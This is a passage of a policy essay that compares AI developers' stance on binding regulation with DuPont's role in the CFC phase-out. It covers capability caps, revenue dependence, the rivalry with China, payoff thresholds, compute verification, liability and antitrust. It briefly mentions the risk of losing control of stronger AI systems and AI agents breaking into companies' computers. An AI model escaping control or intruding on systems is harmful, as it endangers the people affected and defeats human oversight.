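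These mostly don't replace what a pacing rule would restrict. Refrigerator makers wanted cooling and didn't care whether the gas contained chlorine, but AI customers pay for capability, which a pacing rule would hold back. However, the rule would restrict the next model and leave the current ones on sale, so a developer could still earn money by making those models cheaper and fitting them into customers' work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst's note, says that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of 6 to 12 months. It attributes Anthropic's real protection to how deeply its coding tool, Claude Code, is built into customers' systems, which makes it hard for them to switch to another model.

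A cap on AI capability would affect prices differently from a cap on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol made CFCs scarce, which raised their price. A capability cap would limit how good a model can be, not how many people can use it. Weaker rivals could keep improving until they reached the cap, and then all developers would be selling much the same product.

Suppose the leading developer charges $10 for a task that costs it $4, and can do so because its rivals' models are six months behind. If a cap stops the leader from advancing for long enough, the rivals catch up and competition pushes the price down to perhaps $5. The leader's margin falls from $6 to $1, and most of the benefit goes to customers. The leader would save some money on training, but it would not get the kind of windfall the EPA predicted for DuPont.

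### How much developers depend on the product

DuPont got about 2% of its revenue from CFCs, while Anthropic gets almost all of its revenue from its Claude models. Anthropic's securities filing of November 2, 2026, reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The filing also disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

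These commitments make sense only if sales keep growing quickly, so a rule that slowed growth could leave Anthropic paying for computing it couldn't use profitably. Its customers are already asking what they get for their money. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey by the consulting firm Bain in which 40% of companies reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Better models are one of the main ways to persuade such customers to keep spending.

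Anthropic and OpenAI have also been preparing to sell shares to the public. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the profit motive among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown, but also reports that OpenAI was holding off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety efforts.

Google and Meta are more like DuPont in depending little on the product being regulated, since they earn most of their money from advertising. Yet both opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, which sells almost nothing except its models, has been readier to back binding rules. OpenAI depends on its models about as much as Anthropic does and also opposed SB 1047, so neither low nor high dependence predicts support for regulation well.

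Low dependence may therefore matter less than the DuPont case suggests, or other differences between the companies may hide its effect. For example, many people at Anthropic joined because they were worried about AI, whereas people didn't join DuPont's Freon division because they were worried about CFCs. Google and Meta also use AI throughout their advertising businesses, so they may depend on it more than their accounts show. But dependence could still determine how a company responds when a rule becomes expensive. DuPont could absorb the losses if it was wrong about CFCs, while a similar mistake could ruin a company with only one product.

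### Few producers, but no DuPont

Frontier AI has about as few producers as CFCs did. Solomon recalls that perhaps a dozen companies worldwide made CFCs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that international rules could focus on 5 to 10 companies.

DuPont made half of America's CFCs and about a quarter of the world's. No developer has a comparable position across AI as a whole. PitchBook puts Claude Code's share of the market for coding tools sold to businesses at 54%, similar to DuPont's share of American CFC production. But coding is just one important use of AI, and rivals sell products that do similar work.

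The best evidence is how quickly others catch up. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful benchmark because no developer can withdraw them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and that the best American one was about six months behind. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Finke assumes that American models overall are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

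The estimates differ because they measure different abilities, and the leading companies have unreleased models that would widen the gaps. Still, if the leader permanently stopped improving its models, its customers would probably have an equally good alternative within about a year. So a developer that stops alone can't expect much tipping through the market, because its rivals would have no reason to think the product was going away.

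A leading developer may still have political influence. The heads of other developers quickly, if loosely, supported Amodei's September essay, while the other large CFC makers gave no similar support after DuPont's 1986 statement.

The companies whose market positions most resemble DuPont's make chips and chipmaking equipment. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* reports that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the international control list for nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Nvidia could probably slow the industry more than any single developer could, but it has little reason to because it depends heavily on selling chips to developers.

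### Whether a rule would reach foreign rivals

DuPont wanted a treaty so that ICI and Atochem would face the same limits. American developers make a similar argument about China, and they have used it both for and against regulation. In testimony to Congress, Anthropic's Clark (2025) said the United States could manage the risks of powerful AI at home but not in China, and recommended export controls and more government testing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how companies have used the rivalry with China to ask for lighter rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

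The concern is reasonable, though also convenient. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were neck and neck, it would "completely rationally make sense" for both to keep pushing because of AI's economic and military value.

Gan (2026) tries to work out in *Agreements Have a Clock* how much room a leading country has. In the model, a follower's progress each month comes from two sources:

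progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term stands for what the follower learns from the leader, for example through published research. Gan sets δ so that this learning closes about a tenth of the gap each month. When the leader stops, the gap shrinks and there is less to learn, so the follower slows down. A follower that starts six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader takes 12 months to catch up.

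This gives the leader more time than its raw lead suggests, but not an unlimited amount. Gan also finds that some domestic rules can backfire, including a delay before a new model can help with research, much like Amodei's waiting period. In Gan's main example, the delay makes the leading country less likely to cause a catastrophe but raises the risk for the world as a whole, because an unregulated follower can catch up when the models are most dangerous. The inputs come from a scenario, and Gan doesn't present them as estimates. The result at least shows that supporters of a domestic rule should say what they expect foreign developers to do.

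In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

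None of this limits what developers in either country may train. It looks more like the Vienna Convention, which also contained no limits, although the delegates there at least agreed to keep negotiating a binding protocol. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* points out that China already has an extensive framework for regulating AI risks, so American developers can't assume that their Chinese rivals face no regulation.

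An AI agreement couldn't give China the leniency that earlier environmental treaties gave developing countries, because China is a serious competitor in AI. According to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris, What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change*, the Kyoto Protocol did not oblige China to cut its emissions, and this turned American politicians against it. The Montreal Protocol also gave developing countries a ten-year delay, but the Senate approved it unanimously, probably in part because China wasn't a serious competitor to DuPont in 1987.

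### The payoff threshold for a developer

The earlier model can show how much the reach of a rule matters. Take an American developer that would earn 100 with no rule. Congress is considering a moderate domestic law that would leave it with 70, partly because foreign rivals would win some of its customers. If the developer helps to defeat the law, there is some chance, p, that an accident later leads Congress to pass a much harsher one, which would leave it with 40. Supporting the moderate law pays when:

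p > (100 − 70)/(100 − 40) = 50%

If the moderate rule also binds foreign rivals, the developer keeps those customers and earns 85. The threshold falls to:

p > (100 − 85)/(100 − 40) = 25%

A developer that puts p at 35% would therefore lobby against the domestic law and sincerely support an international one. This would look like hypocrisy to outsiders, and in some cases might be, since the company would be calling for global rules while fighting the only bill that had a chance of passing. It's impossible to tell from the payoffs alone whether a company wants an international rule or asks for one because it knows it won't get it.

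The developer also can't secure the international rule alone. Suppose its support has a 20% chance of leading to a rule that binds foreign rivals and otherwise leads to the domestic law. Support is then worth 73 on average, and the threshold is 45%, only slightly lower than for the domestic law alone. So progress in the US-China talks could do more to change developers' positions on domestic bills than any argument about the bills.

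AI developers have another reason to want limits on rivals. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out that they share a reputation, and that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole sector. Suppose that without any rule, there is a 20% chance of an accident somewhere in the industry that would cost our developer 50. Each of the two domestic laws lowers that chance to 15%, and the international rule, which covers everyone, lowers it to 5%. The threshold then drops from 25% to 13% for the international rule, but only from 50% to 48% for the moderate domestic law. A developer that is really worried about accidents should therefore care a lot about who else a rule covers.

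Companies may want a rule even without any threat. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. Each would be better off if both invested more in safety, but neither can rely on the other to do so. In some cases, a legal minimum for both companies raises both their profits, and the paper concludes that such companies should seek regulation. These two companies are partners, though, and direct competitors would have a harder time agreeing on a rule that made them all more profitable.

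### Measuring the harm and checking compliance

By 1988, public measurements showed that ozone was falling. AI has caused some measured harm, such as the July 2026 break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs. But the harm that most pacing proposals are meant to prevent, a loss of control over much stronger systems, hasn't happened, and researchers can't measure it in advance. If a developer insisted on a measured catastrophe before backing binding rules, as DuPont insisted on a measured loss of ozone, the evidence might come too late to be useful.

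Public concern is also less focused. Fauchet cites a June 2026 Pew survey in which 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. People worried about jobs may support quite different rules from people worried about losing control of AI.

Compliance with the CFC limits was fairly easy to check at first because few factories made the chemicals, according to the course notes *LAWS666 — Unit 10 — Background and Issues*. AI chips are similarly concentrated, since they come from a few suppliers and sit in large data centers. Gan describes a plan in which the United States and China would declare their computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centers, and allow training only in audited clusters.

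However, counting chips doesn't measure capability. Finke notes that a limit on training computation wouldn't stop progress, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. The 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence therefore also restricts some research, which would require checking that scientists weren't working on forbidden topics. Such checks would be much more intrusive than reading a factory's production records, and probably less reliable.

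There is also nothing like the air measurements that exposed the illegal CFC-11 in China. A secret training run leaves no chemical trace.

In Gan's model, a pause needs more monitoring the longer it lasts. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats later can reach the frozen frontier faster. In the example, the follower would need 12 months at the start but less than 6 after two years. The other side then has less time to notice and respond, so it has to spend more on monitoring, and after 18.9 months the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. The agreement lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and never starts if it costs twice as much. The precise figures depend on invented payoffs, but the conclusion that cheaper verification makes an agreement last longer seems solid.

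An AI agreement would also need a way to end. CFC makers could close their plants for good, while a developer that accepts a pause is waiting for someone to decide that it is safe to continue. Finke surveyed the Montreal Protocol and other treaties on weapons and the environment, found that none set out specific conditions for ending the treaty entirely, and recommends a fixed period after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing the limits. Conditions that track the real danger are hard to verify, and a simpler test such as a date may have little to do with it. A developer therefore has another reason to hesitate, because it can't tell investors how long the restriction would last.

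### Liability

Solomon thinks the ozone hole made CFC makers worry about lawsuits, but the 1986 documents don't show this, and causation would have been hard to prove. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds that causation is similarly hard to prove for harms that arise when many AI systems interact.

Direct harms are different because when an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, the victim is identifiable and the developer may have a record of what the agent did. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes describes agent failures as a real risk for investors that could lead to legal liability and tighter regulation. On this condition, a developer in 2026 is probably more exposed than DuPont was in 1986 and closer to DuPont's later position on PFOA.

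Lawsuits may not make a company support good rules. One of Solomon's interviewers argued that most companies treat litigation as a cost of doing business, and Solomon agreed that they do as long as the costs are tiny. A company facing larger costs may ask for regulation mainly because it hopes that complying will protect it in court. A bill's liability section is therefore a good place to look for what its corporate supporters want.

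### The antitrust problem

Competitors that agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, whatever their reasons. If the CFC makers had privately agreed to halve their output in 1986, they would have been running a cartel. The treaty let governments impose the same cut legally.

AI companies ran into this problem within a week of Amodei's September essay. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed class of subscribers nationwide. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs consider the executives' public statements of September 12 a large part of an illegal agreement to slow down, and that they say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety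 conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin.

The suit may be weak, because agreeing with an essay isn't obviously an agreement to do anything, but it could still make company lawyers nervous. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from testing models together or sharing information, even when this would clearly be beneficial.

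Much of the debate is about which kinds of collaboration the antitrust agencies should allow. After the agencies asked for comments on collaboration between competitors, the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, called for safe harbors for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. A safe harbor describes conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. Andreessen Horowitz's *a16z Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) supported safe harbors for evaluating models and sharing information about misuse, but said exchanges of plans for future output and innovation should "remain highly suspect." An agreement to pace development would consist largely of such plans.

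The U.S. Chamber of Commerce questions former enforcers and other experts in its series *The Prompt*. Several wanted the agencies to restore their old safe-harbor guidance. When the Chamber asked about AI in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies.

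Hawley's worry is legitimate, because an exemption for safety talks could become cover for talks about prices. But the plaintiffs say they don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. Developers are therefore in roughly the same position as the CFC makers were. Developers can test and compare methods together, as the chemical companies did when they tested substitutes for toxicity, but if they want everyone to slow down, the safest way is to ask for a law. Antitrust risk is one of the stronger reasons for a developer to prefer a binding rule to a private agreement.

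### Signs that support is more than talk

The simplest sign that a company is serious about binding rules is that it backs a bill that would have changed something it did in the past year. It should be able to name a release or training run that the law would have delayed. DuPont's 1986 statement fails this test, and Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 mostly fails it too. Support for a law that set a specific capability level at which a developer would have to stop, with penalties for going past it, would be much more convincing.

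Support is also more informative when the threat of regulation is low. With a hostile White House, a developer that asks for binding rules in December 2026 is probably not motivated mainly by fear of a harsher federal law. But a developer risks little by asking when nothing is likely to pass. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) shows that Amodei was already calling for mandatory testing in June, before the summer's incidents. The harder test will come when a bill is a few votes short and the company has to decide how much to spend to help pass it and whether to accept amendments that make it stricter.

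A company's trade associations, executives and political donations should be consistent with the positions it takes in its letters. If a developer endorses a bill but funds groups that campaign against the bill's sponsors, the funding is probably better evidence of what it wants.

Some of the best evidence may be in financial documents. A company that expects a law to slow its next models should tell investors so, and should avoid signing computing contracts that pay off only if there is no such law. Misleading investors can bring legal penalties, unlike publishing an optimistic essay. Similarly, DuPont's 1988 plans to build plants for making substitutes were more persuasive than its earlier statements because the company would have lost money on the plants if governments had changed their minds.

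Finally, a developer can give up control over the evidence. It could let outside evaluators publish their findings without its approval, or let inspectors test ways to count and monitor its chips before any treaty requires it. Verification is one of the main requirements for an agreement with China, and American developers could start testing it in their own data centers now.
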